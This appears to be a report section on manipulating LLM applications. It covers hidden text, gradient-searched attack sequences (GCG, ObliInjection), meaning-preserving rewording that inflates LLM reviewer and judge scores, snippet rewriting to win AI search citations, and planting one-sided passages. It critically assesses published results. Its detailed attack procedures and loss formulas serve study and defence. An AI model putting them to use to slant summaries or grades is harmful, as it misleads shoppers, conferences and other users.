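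The two methods can support each other. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comment sections and forums. If an assistant has stored such a site as authoritative, it may also give more weight to what a stranger posts there.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links in email, so it probably misses many buttons on websites. It still shows that ordinary companies, not only criminals, will try to influence an assistant without telling the user.

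### When the application reads only what is displayed

Hidden text works only if it reaches the model. If the headphone analyser receives plain review text from the shop's database, invisible characters are the only way left to hide text in a review. The shop can remove most of these characters before the text reaches the model, but it has to keep the ones that some languages and emoji need.

An application can also give the model an image of the page. White text on a white background and invisible characters are then hidden from the model, as they are from a person. Teo and colleagues' review system keeps papers as PDFs because many LLMs can now analyse them as images. This does not guarantee protection, since a service that accepts a PDF may also extract its text and send the model both the text and the images. The user usually cannot tell which method the service uses.

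Text that a browser classes as visible can still be impossible for a person to see, as the transparent elements in Verma and Yadav's test suggest. Some filters therefore compare what the page displays with what the parser extracted. If an application reads only what people see, the attacker has to change the visible text, and anyone who opens the review can read the change.

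## Attack text found by automatic search

A program can find text that steers a summary, so an attacker does not have to write it. The program repeatedly changes a string of tokens and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to give the target response. The resulting short string, called an attack sequence, usually looks to a person like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. It may contain no readable instruction or claim about the product, so a shopper who saw it could tell that something was wrong with the text but not what the attacker wanted.

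### Choosing a better token

A 30-token sequence drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 (a common size for open models in 2023) has about 10^135 possible forms, too many for any program to try. Even finding the best single replacement in an existing sequence would take 960,000 runs of the model, one for each vocabulary token at each position.

The gradient makes the search much cheaper, because its slopes show roughly how each replacement would affect the loss. To predict the effect of a replacement, the program takes the difference between the new token's embedding and the old one's, multiplies each part of the difference by its slope, and adds up the results:

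predicted loss = current loss + sum of [slope × (new number − old number)]

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The current token's numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, and the slopes are −1 and 2. For a candidate token with the numbers 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted change in the loss is −1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.6. For another with 0.1 and 0.9, it is −1 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.4 = +0.9. Only the first candidate is worth trying, because it is predicted to lower the loss. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but a program can make these predictions for the whole vocabulary after one forward and one backward pass through the model.

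The predictions are rough because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a larger one. A replacement that is predicted to lower the loss may actually raise it. The program therefore uses the predictions only to narrow the choice. It runs the model on a small number of promising versions, measures the loss of each and continues from the version with the lowest loss.

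Researchers first used this idea in 2018 against programs that classify text. The best-known version for LLMs, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appeared in 2023 as a way to make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. It needs white-box access.

The loss depends only on how likely the target response is, not on grammar or sense, so the search readily produces strings nobody would write. An attacker can add a second term that penalises unnatural text, but this rules out many strings that would otherwise work.

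### A loss that emphasises the crucial tokens

In their April 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues created the target response by changing only one essential detail of the model's ordinary answer. This complicates the search because the model would have written nearly all of the target response anyway, so the loss is already low before the attack has any effect.

They dealt with this by counting the essential tokens twice, once as part of the whole response and once on their own:

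loss = (1 − w) × CE(whole target response) + w × CE(crucial tokens)

CE stands for cross-entropy, here the average per token of the same negative logarithms used in the loss described earlier. The weight w lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the target response has 140 tokens, 5 of which make up the false link. The model gives each link token a probability of about 5%, which is a loss of 3.0, and each of the other 135 tokens a probability of about 90%, which is a loss of 0.1. The plain average loss is (5 × 3.0 + 135 × 0.1) / 140, or about 0.20. That is low enough to suggest near success, even though the chance that the model writes all five link tokens in a row is about one in three million. With w at 0.5, the weighted loss is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 3.0, or about 1.60.

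The weighting also changes which replacements the search selects. Suppose one replacement lowers the loss on each link token from 3.0 to 2.0, and another lowers the loss on each of the other tokens from 0.1 to 0.05. The plain average falls by 0.036 for the first and 0.048 for the second, so a search that used it would select the second and make no progress on the link. The weighted loss falls by 0.52 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the weighted search selects the first.

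If w were close to 1, the search would give almost no weight to the rest of the answer, and a false link in the middle of nonsense is unlikely to fool anyone. Zhang and colleagues do not compare the weighted loss with the plain one, so their results do not show how much the weighting helped.

Each round of their search began by checking whether the model's answer already contained the false detail. If it did, the search stopped. Otherwise the program calculated the gradient, made 32 new versions of the sequence by changing one randomly chosen token in each, and continued with a version that had a lower loss. The average search took about 136 rounds, or roughly 4,300 versions, which is a tiny fraction of the number needed to find even one best replacement by trying every option.

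### Results when the attacker controls the whole document

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 30 documents against three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). They tested each model at two values of temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. The attack succeeded in 159 of 180 attempts (88.33%). The attack sequences averaged about 30 tokens in prompts of about 600.

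The three models were about equally vulnerable. The attack failed on two to five documents across the six combinations of model and temperature. The larger Llama model had the highest success rate, and the researchers suggest that the attack sometimes made smaller models go completely off topic. However, the two Llama models differed by only one document at each temperature, which could easily be chance.

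The search stops at the first answer with the false detail, so a sequence might succeed once by luck and then fail for the next user. This was probably uncommon, because sequences found at the lower temperature still had a success rate of 86.67% when the researchers ran them at the higher one.

Changing the prompt template weakened the attack more. The original template described the situation, then gave the content and finally the question. The new one put the question first and dropped the description. On average, 56.56% of the working sequences still worked after the change, ranging from 46.43% for the larger Llama model to 64.00% for Mistral. Counting the documents on which the search had already failed, an attacker who wrongly assumed the original template would have succeeded in 45 of 90 attempts.

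The researchers then tried the attack on the question-answering application ChatChat, with Mistral 7B as its model. Of the 26 sequences that reached the model, 20 produced the false answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the six failures may have occurred because the application decoded unusual characters incorrectly. Across all 30 documents, the attack succeeded slightly more often with PDFs (10 of 14) than with Markdown (6 of 10) or HTML (4 of 6), but these groups are too small for a useful comparison.

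In *Imperceptible Content Poisoning in LLM-Powered Applications*, published later the same year, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to five models and four popular applications. On average, the attack succeeded 89.60% of the time on the models and on 72.00% of the content in the applications. Their guide to reproducing the study describes the material as real documents from the Internet. The paper's abstract reports only these averages and does not name the applications, so it is unclear from the abstract whether a review analyser was among them.

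In both papers, the success rate was around 20 percentage points lower in applications than on the models alone. Parsing and retrieval apparently provide some accidental protection, though much less than a user would want. The April paper tested models from 2023, so its rates are best treated as historical. Those rates also come from tests in which the attacker could place the sequence anywhere in the document, including next to the fact it was meant to change.

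### One review among many

A headphone buyer who submits one of 100 reviews is in a weaker position. The buyer does not know which reviews the application will select, how many it will use, what order they will appear in, or what instruction the developer wrote. A shop might sort reviews by date or helpfulness, or shuffle them to make attacks harder.

The order of the reviews matters because the model processes an attack sequence in the context of everything before it, and because later reviews can weaken its effect. A search that uses one fixed order may find a sequence that works only after a particular review or only at the end of the prompt. If the same sequence is in 40th place instead, the model processes 60 honest reviews after it before starting the summary.

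An attacker can make the problem easier by planting more text. *PoisonedRAG* (2025) reports a 90% success rate from planting five texts per question in a question-answering system with millions of documents. In such attacks, the planted texts often make up most of what the model receives, and success falls sharply when they are a minority. A seller could do the same with fake accounts, but would need a great many to outnumber 99 honest buyers.

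*ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) aims to control a summary of reviews by altering only one of them. In the attack's standard form, the altered review is a plain command to print a particular sentence, with a string of tokens found by automatic search on each side. The first string is meant to make the model disregard the reviews it has already read, and the second to make it disregard those that follow. If this works, the number of honest reviews offers little protection, because the model is no longer summarising them.

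### Searching without knowing the order

The attack minimises what Wang and colleagues call the order-oblivious loss. In the notation used earlier, with x′ for the altered review and t for the target response, it is

L(x′) = E[ ℓ( P(σ(S, x′)), t ) ]

S is a random sample of other reviews, σ puts them and the altered review in a random order, and P builds a prompt from the result. The loss ℓ is low when the model is likely to answer that prompt with t. E is the expected value, or the average over all possible samples and orders.

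In an invented case with three positions, review A has a loss of 0.2 when it comes last, but 6.0 when it comes first or in the middle. Review B has a loss of 1.0 in every position. A search that always puts the altered review last would choose A. The order-oblivious loss is about 4.1 for A and 1.0 for B, so a search that minimises it would choose B, which works reasonably well in every position.

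The attacker can calculate this loss without the real reviews. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the product's name, category, features, description and price, and asked it to invent 100 varied customer reviews. They also had it write a plausible instruction for a review analyser, to use in place of the developer's secret one.

With 100 reviews there are far too many orders to check, so the program estimates the average from a few random ones. The estimates vary from one draw to the next, and a weak candidate can look strong after a lucky draw. Standard GCG compares candidates only on the current round's estimates. The researchers' own search, orderGCG, keeps a record across rounds:

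1. The program starts with one version of the altered review and builds up a shortlist of the best versions found so far.
2. In each round, it draws a new sample of invented reviews and several random orders.
3. For each version on the shortlist, it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements at every position it is allowed to change.
4. It combines some of these replacements at random to make new versions.
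5. It measures every shortlisted version again on the new sample and updates that version's average loss over all rounds. A new version takes the place of the worst one if its loss is lower.
6. After 200 rounds, it tests the versions on the shortlist with another set of invented reviews and selects the one that most often produces the target response.

The last step uses the success rate because the version with the lowest estimated loss did not always work most often. A version that makes the shortlist by luck tends to drop out as later rounds correct its average.

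### The test on Amazon reviews

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used 100 Amazon products with 100 reviews each, averaging 40 tokens per review. They searched for one altered review that would work on ten of the products, then measured its success on those same ten, using 50 random orders for each. The target response was "The product is useless!", and they counted any output containing "useless" as a success.

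They tested seven open models: Llama 4 Scout and six small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The average success rate was 99.0%, and no model was below 98.0%.

The researchers compared their attack with three earlier ones that they adapted to the task. The Combined Attack is handwritten text stating that the task is complete and giving a new one. Neural Exec searches automatically, keeping the texts in one fixed order. JudgeDeceiver, which Gong and other colleagues had designed to make an LLM prefer one answer over others, tries the altered text in different positions but does not shuffle the rest. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of their own attack. One combined the order-oblivious loss with the standard GCG search, and the other used the new search but kept the reviews in a single order. They repeated the whole comparison on news summaries and on questions that a model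 answers from Wikipedia passages.

| Attack | Reviews (1 of 100 altered) | News articles (1 of 6) | Wikipedia passages (1 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack | 5.9% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| Order-oblivious loss, standard search | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Fixed order, new search | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| ObliInjection in full | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

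The earlier attacks seem to have been weak at least as much because of their search method as because they ignored ordering, which Wang and colleagues consider the main cause. In their review tests, the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with the new search and a single fixed order, but only 28.0% of the time with the standard search and the order-oblivious loss. Ordering still made a large difference for some models. On Mistral 7B, taking random orders into account raised the success rate from 64.2% to 99.2%.

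JudgeDeceiver averaged 56.8%, but its results ranged from 0.2% on Llama 4 Scout to 99.2% on one of the Qwen models. An attacker who knew which model the shop used might have done well with this older method. The team gave all the searches roughly the same amount of computing, but the earlier attacks were developed for other tasks, so some advantage for ObliInjection was to be expected.

An attacker can also use this method to get a favorable or neutral summary. The average success rate was 97.7% with "The product is amazing!" as the target and 98.8% with "The product is average." These two rates are slightly less certain than the 99.0% for "useless", because a summary written without an attack might well mention amazing sound or average battery life. The researchers read the outputs and found no keyword used with the opposite meaning, but they do not report what share of summaries contained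 the same words without an attack.

A single altered review could work against a large part of a shop's catalogue. On the 90 products that the search had not used, the average success rate was 97.1%, with a low of 89.8% on Llama 3 8B. The search on ten products took less than four hours on one A100, a high-end processor for AI work, for every model except Llama 4 Scout, which took about 13 hours on two newer processors.

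The attack worked on 100 real reviews, even though the invented reviews differed considerably from the real ones in length and content and the search used only ten reviews at a time, including the altered one. The guess at the developer's instruction mattered more. When GPT-4o wrote a shorter and less detailed instruction, success rates across the seven models ranged from 79.8% to 97.0%, instead of 98.0% to 99.8%.

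These results apply to an application that passes the full text of every review to a single model. Wang and colleagues mention Amazon's review summaries as an example of an application at risk, but they ran their tests on Amazon's reviews, not on its summary feature. An analyser that splits reviews into sentences and selects only the relevant ones might discard the tokens found by the search or separate them from the command. One that first paraphrases each review might also break up the sequence, although the attack could take effect during the paraphrasing. The limit of 100 reviews came from the researchers' hardware, and some products have thousands.

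### Models whose weights are secret

Companies do not publish the weights of their leading commercial models, so Wang and colleagues also searched on several open models at once and tested whether the result transferred. They averaged the loss over these models and restricted the search to tokens found in every model's vocabulary.

Adding models to the search greatly raised the success rate when the target was another open model. On Falcon3 7B, the rate rose from 0% with one model to 95.6% with four. The gain was smaller on GPT-4o, where the rate never exceeded 3% with one to four open models and reached 24.0% with five. The rate did not rise steadily (it was back at 0% with four models), so the improvement with the fifth may be partly due to luck.

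The rate on GPT-4o rose to 95.2% when the researchers also used probabilities from OpenAI's API, which returned the 20 most likely choices for each token of an answer. The program used these probabilities to estimate how close each candidate review was to producing the target sentence, while the open models still supplied the gradients. An ordinary user sees only the finished text, so this method requires more than strict black-box access. It also took about 120,000 queries, which the provider might notice.

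The reviews that the team prepared with GPT-4o's probabilities worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. This is the more worrying result for a shop that hides its model's probabilities, since an attacker may be able to prepare the reviews on someone else's model. Both closed models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for their successors.

The headphone seller would still have to find out which model the shop uses. Sometimes this is easy. Google's required label, "Summarized with Gemini", identifies the model family, though not the version or the prompt.

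### How the altered text looks to people

Whether these attacks are imperceptible depends on where the attacker puts the sequence. In the April 2024 tests, Zhang and colleagues hid it in parts of the document that a reader never sees, so the page looked the same before and after. They report no test with human readers, but this is a minor gap for hidden text because anyone can compare the two displayed pages. If the sequence were visible, a reader would probably stop at 30 disconnected tokens in the middle of a medication guide.

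A plain review form offers almost nowhere to hide text, so the altered review in Wang and colleagues' test is fully visible. It contains an open command to print a sentence, surrounded by meaningless tokens, and no one could mistake it for a buyer's opinion of headphones. The researchers describe ObliInjection as prompt injection. They do not claim that the reviews look benign, and they do not report asking anyone to judge them. This report's definition of content poisoning requires the altered text to look harmless, so the standard form of ObliInjection does not qualify unless the attacker can also hide the text.

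They also tested two other forms. In the first, the search could change every token, including the command. The average success rate dropped to 80.2%, ranging from 63.2% to 98.8% across models. These reviews don't clearly show the attacker's aim, but they are unlikely to read like reviews because the search didn't reward natural language. In the second, an ordinary invented review came before the command and its surrounding tokens. This worked 94.4% of the time.

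A shopper who reads only the first lines would see nothing wrong with that last version. It is imperceptible in the weakest of the three senses, because few people would read it to the end. Its length alone would not make it suspicious, since the longest honest review in the Amazon set was 1,357 tokens. A moderator who read the whole review would notice the odd ending, and a filter that looks for improbable text might flag it too.

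JudgeDeceiver's search penalizes unnatural text. This penalty may explain its lower success rate in the Amazon test, but JudgeDeceiver also differs from ObliInjection in its search method and its treatment of ordering, so the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect. A fairer test would add the same penalty to ObliInjection and have people try to pick the altered review out of a page of honest ones.

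### How the output looks to people

Even if no one opened the altered review, the summary would look suspicious. Of the outputs that Wang and colleagues counted as successes for the "useless" target, 93.1% were exactly the target sentence, and the rest differed only in details such as capital letters. A shopper would see a four-word insult instead of a paragraph. "The product is amazing!" would look almost as odd. The shop could also catch many such outputs with a simple length check.

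Some attackers might not mind. A rival could embarrass the shop or leave a competitor's page without a useful summary this way, at least until someone removed the review. But the headphone seller wants shoppers to believe the summary, so it needs to be a normal paragraph that mentions the good sound and leaves out the hinge or treats it as minor.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to this in the output. Their target responses were ordinary answers of about 136 tokens in which only the essential detail was false, and a user had no reason to doubt them before following the link. But they controlled the entire document, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled one review in 100 and obtained a single crude sentence.

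A seller would need to combine the two, producing a believable paragraph from one altered review. The order-oblivious loss does not rule this out, since it accepts a target response of any length and could use Zhang and colleagues' extra weight on crucial tokens. In practice it would probably be harder, because the model would have to keep drawing on the honest reviews for most of the paragraph, whereas ObliInjection succeeds by making the model disregard them. The attacker would also have to predict much of the wording of a summary based on reviews that the application has not yet selected. Neither team tested this combination, so the 99.0% success rate applies only to attacks that replace a summary rather than slant it.

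## Rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the verdict

An attacker who cannot hide text in the source or risk adding a string of odd tokens can still reword it. A meaning-preserving edit is a visible rewording that leaves the source's facts and claims unchanged. Examples include synonyms, typos, reordered sentences and a more confident tone. One headphone buyer might write "great sound, but the hinge cracked after two months" and another "the hinge cracked after two months, but great sound". Both reviews give shoppers the same two facts. If a review analyser classifies one buyer as disappointed and the other as satisfied, an attacker can exploit the difference without writing anything a moderator would remove.

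The headphone seller can reword the product description and the reviews from recruited buyers, but not the sixty complaints about the hinge. Most experiments in this section tested models that grade papers or answers, so they are only indirect evidence about review analysers.

### The search for a better wording

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the target model's gradients, so the usual method is trial and error. A program proposes several rewordings, discards those that change the meaning, submits the rest to the model and starts the next round from the ones that get the best response.

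Suppose the seller wants to reword the line "The hinge is plastic and has a one-year warranty". A version that mentions the warranty first keeps both facts. A version with "durable plastic" adds a claim, and one with "two-year warranty" changes a fact. The program should discard the last two, even if they would get a better verdict.

In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Masahiro Kaneko used such a loop to raise the scores that LLMs give to scientific papers. It rewrites only the abstract:

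1. A language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
2. The program discards any that differ too much in meaning from the original or read unnaturally.
3. It puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper, has the reviewing model score the paper eight times and averages the scores.
4. It shows the paraphrases and their scores to the rewriting model and asks for new ones that are likely to score higher.
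5. After 32 rounds, it selects the version with the highest score.

With x for the original abstract, x′ for a paraphrase and s for the average score, the program looks for the x′ that maximises

s(x′), subject to sim(x, x′) ≥ 0.85 and PPL(x′) ≤ 1.2 × PPL(x)

Here sim is an automatic score of how similar two texts are in meaning, and PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to a text's words. The search takes about 2,000 queries per paper. Kaneko compares this with roughly 250,000 runs of the model for GCG, the gradient-based search.

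### Rewriting only the abstract

For each of five AI conferences, Kaneko collected 128 preprints that the conference had not accepted and that the LLM reviewers had scored below half the maximum. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which followed the conferences' own instructions for human reviewers. Kaneko also used each of these models, and two open ones, as the rewriting model.

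| Conference (scale) | Average score, original | Average score after the attack, by rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| ACL (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.8–3.8 |
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 4.4–5.7 |

Ordinary paraphrasing, without feedback from the reviewer, added only 0.2 to 0.5 points at the last four conferences. The rewriting model did better when it was given the whole paper rather than only the abstract. Kaneko also had human reviewers' scores for ICLR. The LLM reviewers' scores were slightly lower than the human scores for the original papers, but about one to two points higher after the attack.

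Part of the gain may be luck. An LLM reviewer can give the same paper different scores on different runs, so a search that tries about 250 versions and picks the one with the highest average will favour versions that scored well by chance. The paper does not make clear whether the winning abstract was scored again after being selected, or whether the figure for ordinary paraphrasing is the best or the average of the batch.

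The transfer test is better evidence because a reviewer not used in the search scored the winning abstract. With such a reviewer, the average score across conferences rose from 2.7 for the originals to between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search. About 30% to 60% of the gain carried over. Some of this carried-over gain may come from the choice of papers, since a paper picked for its low score will often score a little higher on a second reading. But an attacker who does not know which model a conference uses can probably still gain something.

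Three PhD students compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. They rated the match in meaning from 0 to 2, where 2 means that every claim and detail is the same. Their average ratings were between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. An average of 1.7 means that between 15% and 30% of the abstracts fell short of a perfect match. The attack mostly keeps the meaning, but some of the rewritten abstracts may get higher scores because they make a claim that the original did not.

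As the scores rose, the written reviews differed more from the original reviews, but Kaneko found almost no link between the gain in score and the tone of the text. A review analyser that prints both a star rating and a paragraph might therefore give the headphones a better rating without describing them more favourably.

### Typos, synonyms and biblical prose

*Breaking the Reviewer* compared five older ways of editing text. Two add typos or stray punctuation marks, two replace words with near-synonyms, and the fifth rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible. It tested them on 523 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 as reviewers.

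A paper is too long for a program to try edits everywhere. The researchers first had the model review the unaltered paper, then looked for wording that appeared in both the paper and the review. They took this overlap as a sign of which passages most influenced the model and edited only those. The search usually took 25 to 70 queries per paper.

They also tested whether people could spot the edits. Thirty-one master's and PhD students saw an altered paper next to a clean one and had to pick the altered one. The students then got a single altered paper and had to find the edited paragraph.

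| Edit | Attack success rate | Picked the altered paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 81–91% | 62% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation | 77–87% | 88% | 69% |
| Synonyms from a table of similar words | 85–92% | 63% | 26% |
| Substitutes proposed by a language model | 71–90% | 50% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 82–92% | 73% | 21% |

The success rates look inflated. The reviewer scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers counted an attack as a success if the total rose by even one point. The average rise was 2.4 to 4.7 points out of a possible 80, or about half a point per aspect. The researchers report no comparison with unaltered papers scored dozens of times, which would show how often the best of many runs gains a point by chance.

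The changes in the reviews themselves are more relevant to summaries. Each review labelled its sentences as praise or criticism of a particular aspect. After the attacks, the average number of critical labels fell by 0.2 to 2.3, while that of positive labels changed by less than 0.4 in either direction. Llama 3.3 praised the papers slightly less but still gave higher scores because it dropped many more criticisms. This effect would suit a headphone seller who wants the summary to leave out the hinge and doesn't need extra praise. The finding is less certain for GPT-4o. In a second set of 427 papers, its figures for criticism have the opposite sign to those of the other three models, so its criticism may have increased.

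The human test supports the idea that readers miss substituted words, but it is small. For the substitutes proposed by a language model, 72% of participants said they could not tell which paper was altered. The 50% accuracy appears to cover only the rest, perhaps eight or nine people. However, participants knew that someone had tampered with one of the papers. An ordinary reader has no such warning and would probably assume that a typo was accidental.

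An edit that nobody notices can still change the meaning. In one published example, replacing "implicit" with "explicit" reverses a technical claim, yet edits of this kind received an automatic similarity score above 0.98 out of 1.

### Learning which style a judge rewards

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, attacked LLM judges, which are models that grade the answers of other models. Earlier research had found that such judges favour certain styles regardless of content. Yang and colleagues turned these preferences into a menu of eight edits:

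- a more cheerful tone
- an invented book citation
- extra length without new facts
- a statement that most earlier evaluators liked the answer
- an interesting but irrelevant detail
- formatting such as bold type and headers
- conversion to a structured data format
- an emoji

Their program, BITE, learns which edit to use on which text. In each of 25 rounds, it takes one of the three best answers so far, picks an edit, has a small language model carry it out and submits the result to the judge. The choice of edit is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that has paid best and machines that might pay better. BITE picks the edit b with the highest value of

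x·θ_b + α √(xᵀ A_b⁻¹ x)

The list of numbers x represents the question and the current answer. The weights θ_b come from the results of edit b so far, so the first term is the expected gain in score. A_b records the texts on which the program has already tried the edit. The second term is large when the program has rarely tried the edit on similar texts, and it shrinks with each attempt. The constant α sets how much the program experiments.

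On standard chatbot tests, BITE raised the scores from five judges by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. It also worked on factual questions, where style should hardly matter, gaining 2.85 points on one set. On that same set, picking edits from the menu at random gained 2.73 points, and repeatedly asking a model to improve the answer generally gained 1.86. Learning which edits to pick therefore added little. Most of the effect came from using a varied menu and keeping the best of 25 attempts, which an attacker could do without any mathematics.

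All the judges favoured longer answers and italics, but they differed on much else. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. An answer tuned to one judge often failed to work on another. With the abstracts, by contrast, a good part of the gain carried over, but the two studies measured this differently. Yang and colleagues counted how many successful attacks also worked on a second judge, while Kaneko compared average scores.

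To check that the edits kept the meaning, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the answers before and after each type of edit, on a scale from −1 to 1. Extra length and the structured format scored 1.000, formatting 0.991, the cheerful tone 0.887 and the invented citation 0.717. The two lowest scores are unsurprising, since a cheerful account of a cracked hinge plays down the problem and an invented book is a false claim. The statement about earlier evaluators is also invented, yet it scored 0.940. At least two of the eight edits therefore do not meet the definition of a meaning-preserving edit. The success rates cover all eight edits, so they do not show how much an attacker could gain from honest edits alone.

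Yang and colleagues also applied BITE to automated peer review, where the average score from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.67 to 7.63, while the average from o3-mini rose only from 7.43 to 7.67. They warn that authors could inflate the scores of their own papers this way. However, their appendix describes the edited texts as reviews of papers, not the papers themselves, so the result may be weak evidence of what an author could do.

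### Getting chosen as a source

An application has to select a text before summarising it. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, tested whether rewording could affect this selection in AI overviews, the generated answers that search engines show above their results. An overview cites a few of those results, and the model often receives only a title, an address and a short extract, or snippet, from each page.

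Smirnov used about 3,000 shopping queries from an Amazon dataset and collected up to ten real search results for each. In a first test with 90 queries, a model chose the three most relevant results seven times for each query, with variations such as a different order or a reworded prompt. For 48 of the queries, at least one result was chosen all seven times. Smirnov treats this as proof of bias because nearly all the results were relevant. But a model that consistently identified the most useful result would also choose it every time, so the test does not distinguish bias from good judgement.

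The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite snippets. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that achieve a goal, which makes similar outputs more likely. The rewriter received a reward when the overview model cited its snippet, and a smaller one for keeping to the original length. Without the length reward, it wrote longer snippets, which the overview model was more likely to cite.

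The training failed when the rewriter was given only the snippet it had to rewrite, but succeeded once it was also given the competing snippets. On 90 new queries, the overview model cited the rewritten snippets more often than the originals. Smirnov concludes that a page gets cited because its wording is better than that of its competitors, not because the wording is good in itself. The method worked on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano but not on GPT-5 mini, which seemed to choose mainly by web address.

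The rewritten snippets were not always faithful to the originals. The rewriter was instructed to take the best from competing snippets, and Smirnov had dropped a reward for staying close to the original because it slowed training. In one example, the rewritten snippet for Walmart's gift card page included details from other shops' snippets, such as where customers could redeem the cards. A person might find the new text unremarkable, but Walmart's page may not support it.

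Smirnov also made three attempts to get harmful or irrelevant content into the overview, and two failed. When the harmful text was in the snippet to be rewritten, the rewriter left it out. When it was in the page's title, the overview model did not cite the page. In the third attempt, Smirnov put a dangerous use for a watch strap into a competing snippet. The rewriter copied it into its own text, and the overview model cited the result. A seller who uses such a tool could therefore spread a claim that a rival planted. Smirnov tested the attacks on very few examples and expects all three would sometimes work.

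This study is the closest of these to a shopping application, but its overview model returned only the numbers of the three results it picked. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can affect which sources a model picks, but not whether it affects how the model describes the product. For the headphone analyser, the equivalent would be rewording a recruited buyer's sentence about durability so that it is more likely to be among the 20 that reach the model.

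### True passages that give one side

An attacker can also leave every existing sentence unchanged and alter the mix of passages the application retrieves. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) studies applications that answer open questions from retrieved passages, such as whether a government should tighten its rules on carbon emissions. The attacker publishes passages that are accurate and well written but all favour one side. If the application retrieves them, they displace passages with other views.

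Wu and Saxena needed a way to measure which side a passage takes. They start with several passages that answer the same question from different standpoints and turn each into a single embedding that represents its meaning. Because the topic is the same, the embeddings should differ mainly in stance. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction u along which they vary most. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along that direction:

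PS(d) = u·E(d)

where E(d) is the embedding of d. The researchers checked the score on 350 passages about 50 questions, and it ranked them in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2 did (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

The attacker has a language model write eight passages with different views, picks the one with the most extreme score and generates ten more with the same stance. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject. In the main test, with 452 controversial questions and a collection of Wikipedia pages, 86% to 88% of these passages leaned the intended way and matched the question more closely than the existing pages. The application passed only five passages to the model, so ten planted ones could fill all five places. The slant of the retrieved passages carried over to the answers of all three models tested, even though the prompt included an instruction to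 think critically. The attack had less scope with questions that left little room for opinion.

Wu and Saxena describe the planted passages as factually correct, but their evidence does not fully support that claim. An automatic fact-checker could not judge about 70% of the sentences, planted or not. Of the rest, it supported 73% to 79% of the planted sentences and 63% of the ordinary ones. The planted passages were no less accurate than Wikipedia by this evidently rough measure.

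A headphone seller could do something similar by asking only satisfied customers for reviews. Ten buyers could truthfully report that their hinges have held for a year. If the analyser selects 20 sentences about durability, half might come from these ten reviews, even though most buyers who mention the hinge say it cracked. A shopper would object to none of the ten, but the summary would describe opinions as evenly divided.

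### From grades to summaries

None of these five studies tested summaries of product reviews. ObliInjection used real Amazon reviews, but the altered review contained an explicit command. The evidence on rewording comes from models that score papers, grade answers, choose search results or answer controversial questions. A review analyser might react differently for several reasons.

An attacker can see at once from a grader's score whether a rewording helped. With summaries, the attacker would need a second model to rate how favourable each summary is, and that model's errors would add noise to the search. The search would also require many summaries, and even BITE's 25 queries would take a long time on a shop's website, where the summary changes only occasionally. The attacker would therefore have to practise on a replica.

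A grader also has a legitimate reason to respond to wording, since conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity and a clearer abstract may deserve a slightly higher score. A summary of headphone reviews, by contrast, should not depend on how well each buyer writes. A grader also assesses a single paper or answer, while the seller's reworded review is one of 100 being summarized.

However, rewording with too little effect to change a grade might still soften a summary, and reworded sentences would carry more weight if the analyser were more likely to select them. Rewording could therefore plausibly slant a review summary, but the rates above don't measure how often it does so, or by how much.

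### Persuasion and manipulation

Everyone who writes a review or a product description, including an honest seller, chooses words for their effect. A shop or a conference therefore needs some way to distinguish ordinary word choice from an attack.

The simplest rule would allow any text that is true and visible. A moderator could apply it to a single review without guessing at motives, and people would still be free to present their work well, including with an LLM's help. The rule would forbid BITE's invented citation and the borrowed claims in Smirnov's snippets, but it would permit a campaign of accurate, one-sided reviews and an abstract tuned over 2,000 queries.

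A conference might look instead at how the author arrived at the text. Asking a model once to improve an abstract is ordinary editing, but submitting hundreds of versions to a copy of the reviewer and keeping the highest-scoring one shows an intention to exploit it. Ordinary paraphrasing also raised the scores much less than the search did, which supports this distinction. However, advertisers routinely test many versions of a headline on people, and few would call that an attack. The rule is also hard to enforce, because an abstract found by a search could be identical to one written without it.

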